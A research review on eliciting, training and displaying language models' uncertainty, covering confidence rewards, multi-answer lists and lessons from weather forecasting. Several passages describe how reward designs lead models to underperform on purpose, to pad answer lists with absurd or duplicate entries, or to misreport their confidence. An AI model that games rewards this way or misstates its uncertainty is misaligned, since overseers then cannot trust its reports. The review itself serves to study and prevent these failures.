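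### Which of these distributions is the model's belief?

Sampling a model's answers, asking it to state a distribution, and using a probe can each give a different distribution for the same model. Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions. For only 592 of them, the answer the model was most likely to generate was also the one it rated most likely to be correct.

Researchers also differ in how they define what they are trying to draw out. Kirchhof and colleagues use what a model "believes" as shorthand for the answers it could give if sampled many times. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. They pair each correct answer with an incorrect one and take the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. By this definition, a model can know who makes the Volvo B58 when a probe scores the answers, but not when the scores are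 its generation probabilities.

The sampling distribution is the easiest to define, and it predicts what the model will write. But the headache example is a strong argument against treating it as the model's belief. A model that names ibuprofen 60% of the time and acetaminophen 30% of the time might be certain that both are correct. The frequencies describe how often it chooses each answer, not how likely each answer is to be true. For questions with one correct answer, the two are often close, but the Volvo case shows they can still differ a lot.

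There are also problems with treating the probed distribution as the model's real belief. Piskorz and colleagues' probe estimates the sampling distribution, so it isn't an independent alternative to sampling. Gekhman and colleagues' probe does estimate correctness, but it was trained on answers labeled right or wrong. Its scores therefore depend partly on the researchers' choices, and another probe might rank the same answers differently. The stated distribution at least directly addresses what is likely to be true, but it changes with the wording of the prompt and tends to be overconfident.

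An overseer probably doesn't need to settle which of the three distributions is the model's real belief. Each is a forecast, so a tester can compare them on bridges with known dates, using the logarithmic score. The best forecast may be a combination. DINCO, for example, averages a sampled probability with a corrected stated one, and the average was better calibrated than either alone for most of the models tested.

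A response can also be less faithful to the samples but more accurate about the world. Qwen 2.5 72B's summaries after reasoning were less faithful than its single answers, but they included the correct answer on 74% of questions, compared with 71% for the single answers. Longer replies have more chances to include the right answer, so this is only weak evidence that the extra candidates were well chosen. A score that penalizes probability placed on wrong candidates would test whether they were.

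Keeping a model's stated and sampled distributions separate matters more when testing whether the model is honest. A model that states a 95% probability for 1874 but gives that date in only half of its samples may be misreporting its uncertainty, even if 1874 is correct. A tester who combined the two distributions would miss that mismatch.

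## Can training make models report several answers with probabilities?

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, can teach small language models to list several answers with a probability for each. In the main experiment so far, the trained model's lists contained more correct answers than repeated sampling did, but on one of three tasks its probabilities were far too high. Ordinary training discourages such reports because it rewards correct answers but not honestly expressed uncertainty. The experiments cover names, programs and estimated quantities, but not half-remembered dates, which need a different reward.

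### Why models learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They argue that such errors are expected after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their proof turns the model into a judge of true and false statements. The judge sees an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

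error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − small corrections

A model with no information about a birthday can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones. The judge then gets about half of its cases wrong, so the bound puts the error rate for written answers close to 100%.

For facts that follow no pattern, a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem's bound includes correction terms, one of which is small only if the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining encourages. A model could avoid errors by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem is a reason to expect many answers about obscure facts to be guesses, but it doesn't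 show that models must present those guesses as facts.

Kalai and colleagues blame grading for models' tendency to guess when they are unsure. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model gives 1874 a 60% chance of being close enough, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4L points on average.

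| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering 1874 | Confidence needed to make answering worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Above 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | Above 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | Above 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | Above 90% |

In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested penalties on four leading models of the time with 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would make the model look worse on a leaderboard based on accuracy. With a penalty of 1 point, however, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the prompt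 announced a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Under a penalty like this, the model still only chooses whether to answer, and with L = 3 an honest model declines the bridge question.

### Rewarding the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence q with its answer, using the reward

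reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is a Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the best q is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model also does best to choose its most probable answer. An honest "1874, 60%" earns 0.36 on average.

Averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalties over many thresholds produces rewards like this one, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows. The Brier version works as if the model stated q and someone then drew a threshold t at random, with density 2(1 − t). The answer counts only if q is above t, and a wrong answer that counts loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score over all thresholds is exactly the formula above.

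Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions with supporting paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The new reward led to a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a reward for correctness alone, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with the other). Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error only to 0.34. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.21, which is about half the untrained model's 0.40 but still large.

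Small changes to the formula can teach a model to fail on purpose. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, an honest 60% earns

0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.07

on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0, which is better. Under this reward, giving up pays whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the Brier penalty has the same effect below 50%.

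Tan and colleagues saw this happen with a 3-billion-parameter model. On the hardest questions with missing evidence, accuracy was 21% with a reward for correctness alone, 10% with the doubled Brier penalty and 2% with the logarithmic one. On the easiest questions, the model lost 16% of its accuracy with the doubled Brier penalty and 68% with the logarithmic one, compared with 54% and 90% on the hardest. This pattern would be expected if the model was choosing where to give up. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the original Brier weighting, accuracy on these questions stayed close to that of the correctness-only model.

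*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model's answers to many questions to set an acceptance threshold, then rewards the model for reporting confidence above the threshold when its answer is correct and below it when its answer is wrong. This suits an overseer who will accept or reject each answer, but it still covers only one answer at a time.

### From one answer to three

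Rewarding only correctness also removes a model's second candidate, for the same reason that the linear score does. If the right probabilities are 60% for 1874 and 40% for 1891, a model that samples its answers in those proportions is right less often than one that always answers 1874. Training therefore pushes the model to always answer 1874, although it has learned nothing new about the bridge. *SanSi* (2026) describes how to correct this for choices among fixed options by subtracting from the reward the probability the model gave to its chosen option. On average, training then follows the Brier score, which rewards the 60/40 split.

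Puri and colleagues found this kind of collapse in medical diagnosis. Thirty samples from a model trained to give one answer contained about four different diagnoses, while ten lists of three diagnoses from a model trained to give several answers contained about eight different ones.

Their method asks for exactly K different answers in one reply. The basic reward is the number of correct answers on the list. A second version adds confidences:

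reward = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) · Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct, and qᵢ is the model's stated confidence in that answer. The model loses its reward if it repeats an answer or, on questions with one correct answer, if its confidences add up to more than 100%.

They trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms, answer questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs missing, and write short Python programs. The table shows results for the basic reward. To get a set of answers from the one-answer model, they either sampled it three separate times or prompted it for three answers.

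| Task | Source of the three answers | Correct answers per set | Top answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One-answer model, three samples | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | One-answer model, prompted for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Diagnosis | Model trained on three | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Missing evidence | One-answer model, three samples | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
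| Missing evidence | One-answer model, prompted for three | 0.23 | 17% | 551 |
| Missing evidence | Model trained on three | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Coding | One-answer model, three samples | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Coding | One-answer model, prompted for three | 0.95 | 35% | 695 |
| Coding | Model trained on three | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

The unit of the third column isn't entirely clear. Puri and colleagues define it as the share of answers that are correct, but the coding figures exceed 1, so they must be counts. The figures for questions with missing evidence must also be counts, where the trained model's list contained the one correct answer 27% of the time. The diagnosis figures could be either shares or counts, but the methods rank the same both ways.

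Part of the benefit comes from prompting the model for different answers, not from training it. On the questions with missing evidence, the prompt alone produced 0.06 of the 0.10 improvement. Training contributed more on diagnosis, where the prompt alone produced only 0.05 of the 0.17 improvement.

The top diagnosis's accuracy fell from 50% to 42%, which matters to anyone who wants only one answer. But the one-answer model's accuracy fell just as far when it was prompted for three, so the drop may come from writing a list rather than from the new reward. On coding, the top answer's accuracy improved, so writing a list doesn't always make the top answer worse.

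### Confidences that add up to 100% too often

The second version of the reward should make the confidences accurate. The table shows the calibration error of the top answer, so that reporting one answer can be compared fairly with reporting three.

| Training | Diagnosis | Missing evidence | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, with Brier penalty | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
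| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with Brier penalty | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The three-answer model did very well on diagnosis and better than the others on coding, though its coding error of 0.37 is still poor. On questions with missing evidence, its error was more than twice that of the one-answer model. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's strong tendency to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though fewer than 30% of its lists contained the correct answer. Training could have corrected this, but the model apparently produced lower totals too rarely.

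The reward may also have given too little weight to accurate probabilities. Suppose three answers have true chances of 19%, 5% and 3%, but the model reports 40%, 30% and 30%. This mistake lowers its score by only 0.06 points on average, while one more correct answer adds a full point.

Wang and colleagues had more success with a "None of the above" entry, which holds the probability not assigned to specific answers. They trained three small models with a variant of Damani and colleagues' reward, and gave a reward of −1 to any distribution that didn't add up to 100%. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-4B had a calibration error of 0.25 when trained to give one answer with a confidence, 0.15 with two guesses and 0.09 with a full distribution. Its accuracy was 33–34% in all three cases. Calibration error followed the same order in the other two models. In a separate test without training, removing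 "None of the above" raised Qwen3-4B's calibration error from 0.33 to 0.50.

The results are good evidence for including that entry, but weaker evidence about second and third candidates, because the reward seems to grade only the confidence in the top answer. A model could divide the rest of its probability badly without lowering its reward.

### Padding the list

Puri and colleagues' reward never penalizes an extra answer on average if its confidence is honest. An answer with honest confidence p adds an average of p − p(1 − p)/K, which is never negative, and a hopeless answer given 0% confidence leaves the reward unchanged. The fixed length limits how many useless answers the model can add, but it has to give three answers even when it is certain of one.

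If the model could choose how many answers to list, it could raise its score by adding absurd ones. A calibrated answer of "1874, 60%" has an expected score of 0.36. Adding nine absurd dates at 0% each raises this to 0.58, because the formula averages the Brier penalty over the whole list and the absurd dates have no error. Summing the penalties instead would remove this incentive, since a calibrated answer with probability p would then add p² to the expected score, and an absurd date would add nothing. A small deduction per answer would also keep the list short. With a deduction of 0.01, only candidates with more than a 10% chance would be worth listing.

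A model can also pad its list by rewording the same answer. In the coding task, two programs count as different if their syntax trees differ. In one published example, two of the trained model's three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ mainly in where they store the intermediate results. Some of the improvement on coding may therefore come from writing the same solution twice. For diagnoses, a grader would need to decide in advance whether "bronchitis" and "acute bronchitis" count as one answer or two.

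Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to design rewards for distributions over several answers. They cite a 1966 paper in which Shuford, Albert and Massengill already considered asking for several answers with confidences and giving a fixed bonus if the correct one was on the list.

### Dates need a reward for the whole distribution

A list of three exact answers works badly for the bridge. The three most probable years are 1873, 1874 and 1875, which together have 52% of the probability, so the best list would contain only years from the recall component and omit the years around 1930.

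If the model answers without reasoning first, a trainer who knows the date can train directly on the probabilities the model assigns to the date's digits. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the general point that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the correct option is known, because training on a proper score reaches the same optimum with less noise. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) shows how to do this for numbers. To find the probability of a date before 1874, a program follows the digits 1, 8, 7 and 4 and, at each step, adds the probabilities of the branches that lead to a smaller number. A range needs at most two such paths, so a source that gives only "the 1870s" can also be used for training. The same calculation supports training on the CRPS.

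Once the model reasons before answering, its digit probabilities depend on what it has just written, and reinforcement learning becomes useful again. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, sample 12 numbers for each question and score the whole set with the CRPS. Each number's reward is how much worse the set's score would be without it. In their example, the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. A reward based on squared error ranks 8 last. Under the new reward, 8 earns 0.36, the same as 4, because it is the only answer above the true value, while 3 earns 0.11. *Poly-EPO* (2026) also scores sets of samples and credits each sample for its contribution, but allows other kinds of score.

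Park and colleagues tested their reward on computer code, molecules and artificial data. After every method was recalibrated in the same way, the coverage of 90% ranges was off by an average of 3 percentage points with their reward, 15 with ordinary fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward. This is strong evidence that rewarding each sample separately destroys useful spread, but weak evidence about whether their reward teaches models to reproduce separate peaks. The artificial data came from a mixture of two normal curves, but the main measures were the error and ranking of the average prediction, which can't show whether the model reproduced both components. The CRPS also responds weakly to gaps, and with only 12 samples, the version they use favors a slightly too narrow spread.

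For a half-remembered date, the model could instead write a recalled year, the chance that it is right and a fallback range. A program could turn these into a probability for every year and reward the model with the logarithm of the probability given to the true year. Spreading 1% of the probability over 500 years would limit the penalty. Reporting the full bridge belief would then bring an average penalty of 3.4 nats, compared with 5.2 for reporting the recall component alone and 5.8 for the guess component alone.

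This reward also removes the incentive to fail on purpose. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the model could choose an answer that was certain to be wrong and be perfectly calibrated about it. Here the score always depends on the bridge's true date, whatever year the model recalls. The training questions would still need to include many dates the model remembers wrongly. If it remembered nearly all of them correctly, it would learn to give the fallback range almost no weight and be overconfident about obscure bridges.

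## What should an overseer be shown?

An overseer should usually see the model's main candidate, the chance that it is right, and where the answer probably lies if it is wrong. A hurried person may need only the first two, and a program needs all three as numbers in fixed fields. Weather services warn that averages and box plots hide split forecasts. Experiments with AI advice suggest that people make good use of a short list of alternatives, especially when the list is longer for cases where the model is less certain. But those experiments used labels, yes-or-no predictions or short passages, so they are only indirect evidence about date estimates with two peaks.

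### The bridge report in three forms

In words, the report could read: "There is a 60% chance that the bridge opened within three years of 1874. If it didn't, there is a two-in-three chance that it opened between 1905 and 1955."

As a table, it could give the two pieces of the highest-density region and put everything else in a last row:

| Opening date | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1871–1877 (the date the model recalls) | 60% |
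| 1901–1959 (typical for bridges of this kind) | 30% |
| Any other year | 10% |

A plot could show the belief as dots that a reader can count. Scientific American describes this design, the quantile dot plot, as a number of distinct cases taken from the quantiles of a distribution. With 20 dots, each stands for 5% of the probability. For the bridge, 12 dots fall between 1872 and 1876. The other eight are at about 1892, 1908, 1918, 1926, 1934, 1942, 1952 and 1968, and are closest together around 1930.

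Suppose one historian wants to know whether the bridge was open before 1900, because a local factory started shipping goods by rail that year. Another wants to know whether it was open before 1930. The table shows what each historian could work out from each report, without assuming how probability is spread within a range.

| Report | Open before 1900 | Open before 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Single 90% range, 1873–1959 | 5–95% | 5–95% |
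| Sentence | 60–73% | 60–100% |
| Three-row table | 60–70% | 60–100% |
| Dot plot | 65% (13 dots of 20) | 80% (16 dots of 20) |
| The bridge belief itself | 65% | 80% |

The single range is nearly useless for both questions. A reader who assumed the probability was spread evenly inside it would put the chance for 1900 at about 33%, half the right figure. Only the plot answers both questions. The sentence and the short table are enough for the first historian but not for the second, whose question falls in the middle of the fallback range.

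The plot can also mislead. The dot near 1892 represents a 5% probability spread thinly between about 1876 and 1901, but a reader could easily mistake it for a third candidate date. If the model had a real competing memory of 1891, several dots would be stacked there. A caption would have to explain the difference, and readers in a hurry would skip it.

Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people*, also found that the best display depends on the question. They tested nine displays on well-educated people with little or no technical training, asking them to judge, for example, the chance that a quantity was above a certain value or between two values. A "rusty" knowledge of statistics didn't help, and even people who knew the basics well did worse than the researchers would have liked.

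Some study participants badly misjudged the mean when they were shown only a cumulative curve. The bridge belief would be hard to read from such a curve, which would rise steeply at 1874, stay almost level until about 1900 and then climb slowly. The curve would reach its halfway mark at 1875, although the mean is 1896, and the level stretch, which represents a gap between likely dates, would be easy to overlook.

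### Why the sentence needs numbers

Readers put different numbers on "probably", so "probably 1874, otherwise sometime in the twentieth century" is ambiguous, though it would be more natural to write.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. Each person rated 14 expressions twice, in steps of 5 percentage points. As a group, people ranked the expressions consistently, as in earlier studies, but those studies also found considerable variation between individuals. That variation can matter when a single overseer acts on a report. If one editor reads "probably" as 60% and another reads it as 85%, and both print anything above 80%, only the second will print a claim reported as "probably"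 true.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat this variation as part of what a sentence conveys. They represent a hedged sentence as a distribution over the probabilities readers might take from it, with an average and a measure of how far readers agree. Their program then rewrites a model's answer with hedging words whose average reading matches how often such answers are right, which improved calibration by up to 58%. But language models supplied the readings for their dictionary of hedges, so the result is weaker evidence about human readers. Readers would also still disagree about what better-chosen words mean, whereas writing "60%" removes most of that disagreement.

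### How weather services show a split forecast

The usual chart for a forecast at one place is a box-and-whisker plot, which marks the median, the middle half of the ensemble, the 10th and 90th percentiles and the extremes. ECMWF's *Meteograms*, a page of its user guide, warns that these plots cannot show two peaks in a forecast and will only stretch the boxes. Its example is a cold front of uncertain timing, which gives some members a warm midday and others a much cooler one. The guide refers readers instead to plume diagrams, which draw a line for each member.

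The stretching is bad in the earlier ice-edge forecast, which has 30 members near −2 °C and 20 near −14 °C. The box for the middle half runs from about −13.5 to −1.7 °C, almost entirely across temperatures that no member predicts. Few people would check the thinner boxes, which run out to the 10th and 90th percentiles, but a practiced reader might notice that they are too short for a bell curve. Each is only one or two degrees long, when it should be nearly half as long as the main box.

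The *EPS Products Reference Guide*, a training page from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, gives American forecasters the same warning. One exercise shows a box plot for Richmond, Virginia, with a median of about 4 mm of precipitation and asks for the most likely amount. The correct answer is that you can't tell from the plot. If the ensemble members form separate clusters, the median may fall where there are hardly any members.

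Averages cause a related problem on maps. Suppose every ensemble member predicts a deep storm with gales, but each puts it in a different place. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* explains that the ensemble mean will show only a shallow, spread-out low with weak winds. It says that it is essential to look at the separate members or at probabilities alongside the mean.

Few people can take in 51 small maps, so ECMWF also sorts the members into groups. In its example, a five-day forecast from May 19, 2017, the members form three groups. According to ECMWF's *Clustering*, the member closest to the center of each group represents that group as one weather scenario. ECMWF acknowledges that this shorter summary leaves out information that may be important.

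For the bridge, this would work well with two rival memories, because 1874 and 1891 each represent a narrow group. It would work badly for the guess component, whose representative would be 1930, because a reader who saw "1874 or 1930" would think the model had a reason to name 1930 in particular. A wide component should therefore appear as a range, even if the other entries in the list are single dates.

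The guide's preferred way to express uncertainty is the probability of an event that matters to the user, such as wind above the speed at which they have to act. In one example, Vilnius has a 20% chance of reaching 20 °C and a 25% chance of staying at or below 15 °C, which leaves 55% for the temperatures in between. The same subtraction can reveal a gap between two likely ranges. The ice-edge forecast gives a 59% chance of more than −5 °C and a 40% chance of less than −10 °C, which leaves less than 2% for the temperatures in between. Two thresholds show this split as clearly as a plot does, if someone knows where to place them.

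### A storm with two possible paths

In late September 2025, forecasters saw two distinct possible paths for a disturbance near the Bahamas, later named Imelda. Norcross, in *Does potential Tropical Storm Imelda make landfall in the Southeast*, told the public that the storm faced a "fork in the road". It would either turn right and head out to sea or arc left into the coast of Georgia or the Carolinas.

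At 5 a.m. on September 27, the National Hurricane Center's *Potential Tropical Cyclone Nine Discussion Number 3* (2025) listed which models predicted which track. Most showed the storm turning east, because Hurricane Humberto would pass by and weaken the ridge of high pressure steering it. Two hurricane models and several members of the American and European ensembles showed landfall in the southeastern United States. Six hours later, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Discussion Number 4* (2025) described the split as a "bifurcation of solutions" that also appeared in Google DeepMind's ensemble.

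The official track still had to be one line. It turned east much more slowly than the tracks in most of the models, so it stayed closer to the coast. The second outcome appeared only in the written discussion, which noted that some ensemble members still reached the coast but didn't give their share. The discussion's key messages, which were written for the public, didn't mention two paths. They said it was too soon to be specific about impacts and told residents to have their hurricane plans in place.

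By the next morning, the storm had moved so slowly that it was still south of the point where the paths divided, and the National Hurricane Center judged the turn out to sea more likely in its *Tropical Depression Nine Discussion Number 8* (2025). The forecast position for the morning of October 2 was about 670 km further east than it had been a day earlier. This would have looked like a large, unexplained correction to someone who had followed only the line, but readers of the discussions would have recognized it as one of two announced possibilities becoming more likely.

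The center's advice was sound without any probabilities, because preparing for a hurricane made sense on either path. But an overseer with a half-remembered date often has to choose between printing 1874 and checking it, and that choice depends on the 60%.

### Do people make good use of alternatives?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports the best trial of lists. The researchers recruited 450 people, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions, and registered their main comparisons in advance. People had to name an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing that a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely labels, and the rest saw a conformal set, a list that was short when the model was confident and longer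 when it wasn't.

The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right label about equally often, and told people how often that was. The effect size in the table is the gain in accuracy from variable lists over fixed lists of three, divided by the typical spread between people.

| Task | Lists containing the answer | Average length of variable lists | Effect size | Model's first choice correct |
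|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Emotions | 92% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Names | 98% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 91% |

People did better with variable lists on all three tasks. The gain was largest when the model offered a single label, which suggests that much of the value of variable lists comes from those cases. In the bridge report, the model should therefore omit the fallback range when it is nearly certain of its memory, so that an overseer who sees a second line can infer that the model is less sure.

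Longer lists also seemed to lower accuracy. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with sets that averaged 2.8 labels instead of 2.5, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%. That comparison wasn't part of the registered plan, and the difference is small.

The last column of the table, however, shows that on emotions and names, people with either kind of list did worse than the model's first choice alone. On emotions, a person who always accepted the model's first choice would have been right 67% of the time instead of 59%. Nobody in the trial could do that, because the lists were unordered and gave no probabilities. That seems a strong reason to attach a probability to each entry. The trial also revealed the right answer after every question, so people could learn how far to trust the lists, but an editor who prints a date and never hears about it again can't learn this.

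In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 25% of visual reasoning puzzles right alone and 54–60% right with an AI's prediction. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the prediction made no significant difference to accuracy, but it seemed to change which mistakes people made. When the AI was wrong, people shown probabilities got the right answer in 37.5% of cases, compared with 16.2% for people shown explanations written by a language model. But those shown probabilities also followed the AI less often when it was right, 75.8% of the time compared with 84.2% for those shown explanations.

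Those two effects work against each other. If the rates held for an AI of any accuracy, showing probabilities would lead to more right answers than showing explanations whenever the AI was right less than about 72% of the time. A memory with a 60% chance of being right falls below that threshold, so probabilities should help. The rates are descriptive and come from puzzles, so the exact threshold means little.

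### When the answers disagree

Showing people several complete answers is a cruder way to convey doubt. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, while others wrongly named Germany. When the passages disagreed, people thought the AI was less capable but scored better on questions about what they had read. This improvement in comprehension was clearest with two passages. After accounting for how often a model would produce each combination of passages, the researchers found that showing three lowered comprehension.

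This is encouraging for a report with one main answer and one alternative. But it rests on a single question, and the score measured how well people understood the text, not whether they chose the right country.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested decisions more directly. In it, 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Each participant made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final choice. Three advisers led to better choices than one, but five did no better than three. Each adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, so five advisers should have helped more than three. But the advisers were decision trees trained on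 the same 500 cases, which probably gave them many of the same errors, and the extra reading may have offset any remaining benefit.

People also relied too heavily on advisers who all agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to go along with them, and wide disagreement confused people. Relying too heavily on agreement is a worse problem for an overseer who sees five sampled answers that all give the date 1874, because those answers come from one model with one memory.

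People don't always take disagreement between answers as a warning. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing several responses had no significant effect on how people rated a system, and that some users took differing responses as a sign of broad knowledge. They welcomed differing responses most when they had asked for advice. Someone who reads "1874, or perhaps 1905 to 1955" this way might think the bridge had two notable dates, so the report should state that only one of the dates can be right.

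Noticing an inconsistency also doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which inconsistent explanations changed several secondary measures of how much people relied on an AI, but not how accurate their own answers were. People who doubt an AI's main range need a way to act on that doubt, and a fallback range gives them one by showing where else the answer might be.

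Belem and colleagues also cite three studies from 2024, one of them by Steyvers and colleagues, in which hedges in a model's answers changed how correct people thought the model was. Getting people to adjust their view by the right amount is harder.

### The hurried person, the expert and the program

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) shows how much the reader matters by simulating two extreme readers, an expert verifier who always picks the right label if it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. If both get lists of three labels that contain the answer 90% of the time, the verifier is right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. A longer list can only help the verifier, but each wrong label added hurts the guesser.

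Real overseers fall between the two, and even a sensible one may not know what to do with a bare list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that decision makers have no well-defined best way to use a conformal set. The guarantee covers the set as a whole and gives the reader no rule for choosing an entry or using outside knowledge that favors one.

An editor with forty dates to clear before lunch is in nearly the same position as the guesser. "1874, 60%" is enough, with the fallback range one click away. The editor most needs a threshold for printing a date without checking it, set according to the stakes. If printing a wrong date is 20 times as bad as sending someone to the archive, the editor should check whenever the chance of being right is below 95%. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50% and the editor should print 1874.

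The second peak is most useful to an expert reviewer, who can combine the report with other evidence. Suppose a county historian has a photograph from 1900 that shows the bridge. Nearly all of the guess component lies after that date, so the photograph raises the chance that the memory is right from 60% to 93%. The historian can get close to this figure from the three-row table, but not from the range 1873–1959 or from "1874, 60%", because neither shows how much of the remaining 40% the photograph rules out. If the photograph showed the river with no bridge, it would be just as informative in the other direction, and the historian would start looking around 1930.

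The two-part report also saves reading in the archive, because a searcher can start at 1874. A searcher who worked outward from the middle of the single range would read more than 80 years of newspapers before reaching that year.

A program needs fixed fields, such as a date, a tolerance, a probability and a fallback range with its own probability. It can then apply the editor's threshold or the historian's arithmetic to thousands of answers, and it can also handle the full distribution. It is tempting to have another language model check the answers by reading the sentence instead.

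Belem and colleagues found that seven of the ten models they tested put roughly the same numbers on hedging words as people did. But whether the hedged statement was true affected the models' numbers far more than people's, even though the question was only what the speaker believed. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, in which scientists called a claim "probable". When the claim was that humans are the main cause of climate change, the headline said that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, the headline described a "possible link".

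A checker with this habit would discount "1874 is likely" if its own memory favored 1891, and then report its own doubt as the first model's. The overseer would not see that the two models disagreed, which is useful evidence. The tests used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at separating their own beliefs from another model's, but passing the first model's confidence as a number in a field, such as "0.60", avoids the problem.

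### Too long, too precise or too safe to be wrong

The most practical worry about reports with several peaks is how much people would have to read. If every date in a long document came with a table, people would stop reading the tables. A second line should appear only where it could change a decision. Cresswell and colleagues' variable lists averaged fewer than two entries on two of the three tasks, and people were quickest with them on those tasks, although on the emotion task they were quickest with no list. The worry remains serious for obscure facts, where most answers would need a second line, and a document full of those probably needs a fact-checker more than a better display.

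The model isn't precise enough to distinguish a weight of 60% from 58%, but many decisions barely depend on the exact weight. The archive searcher should start with the years around 1874 as long as the memory has more than about a 10% chance of being right, and the strict editor should check anything below 95%. If the true weight is 60% and the model reports 70%, its average logarithmic score worsens by only about 0.02 nats, compared with 1.5 nats if it merges the peaks into one normal curve.

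Rounding probabilities to the nearest 10% is a reasonable compromise, except near the ends of the scale, where 95% and 99% lead to different decisions. Replacing the number with a word like "likely" would only leave the reader to guess what probability it means. The objection to giving numbers is strongest when nobody has checked the model's probabilities against known answers. In that case, the report should include a warning that they are untested, because a stated 60% could as easily be 30%.

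The last objection is that a model that lists enough alternatives can never be proved wrong. If it dates a bridge to "1874, or else some time in the twentieth century", the answer sounds informative, but almost any record found in the archive would be consistent with it. This objection holds for a single bridge, and an overseer who checks one date learns little about the model's honesty.

An overseer can check a model's stated probabilities across many bridges. If a model gives 100 recalled dates a 60% chance each and only 45 turn out right, the shortfall is about three standard errors, which would be very unlikely if the dates were independent and the 60% were accurate. Hedging more broadly wouldn't help the model, because the logarithmic score penalizes unnecessary breadth. A model that spread its probability evenly over two centuries for every bridge would average about 5.3 nats, compared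 with 3.4 for reporting its actual belief about each bridge, and lower is better. These checks require someone to store the full reports, not just the printed dates, and look up the correct answers.
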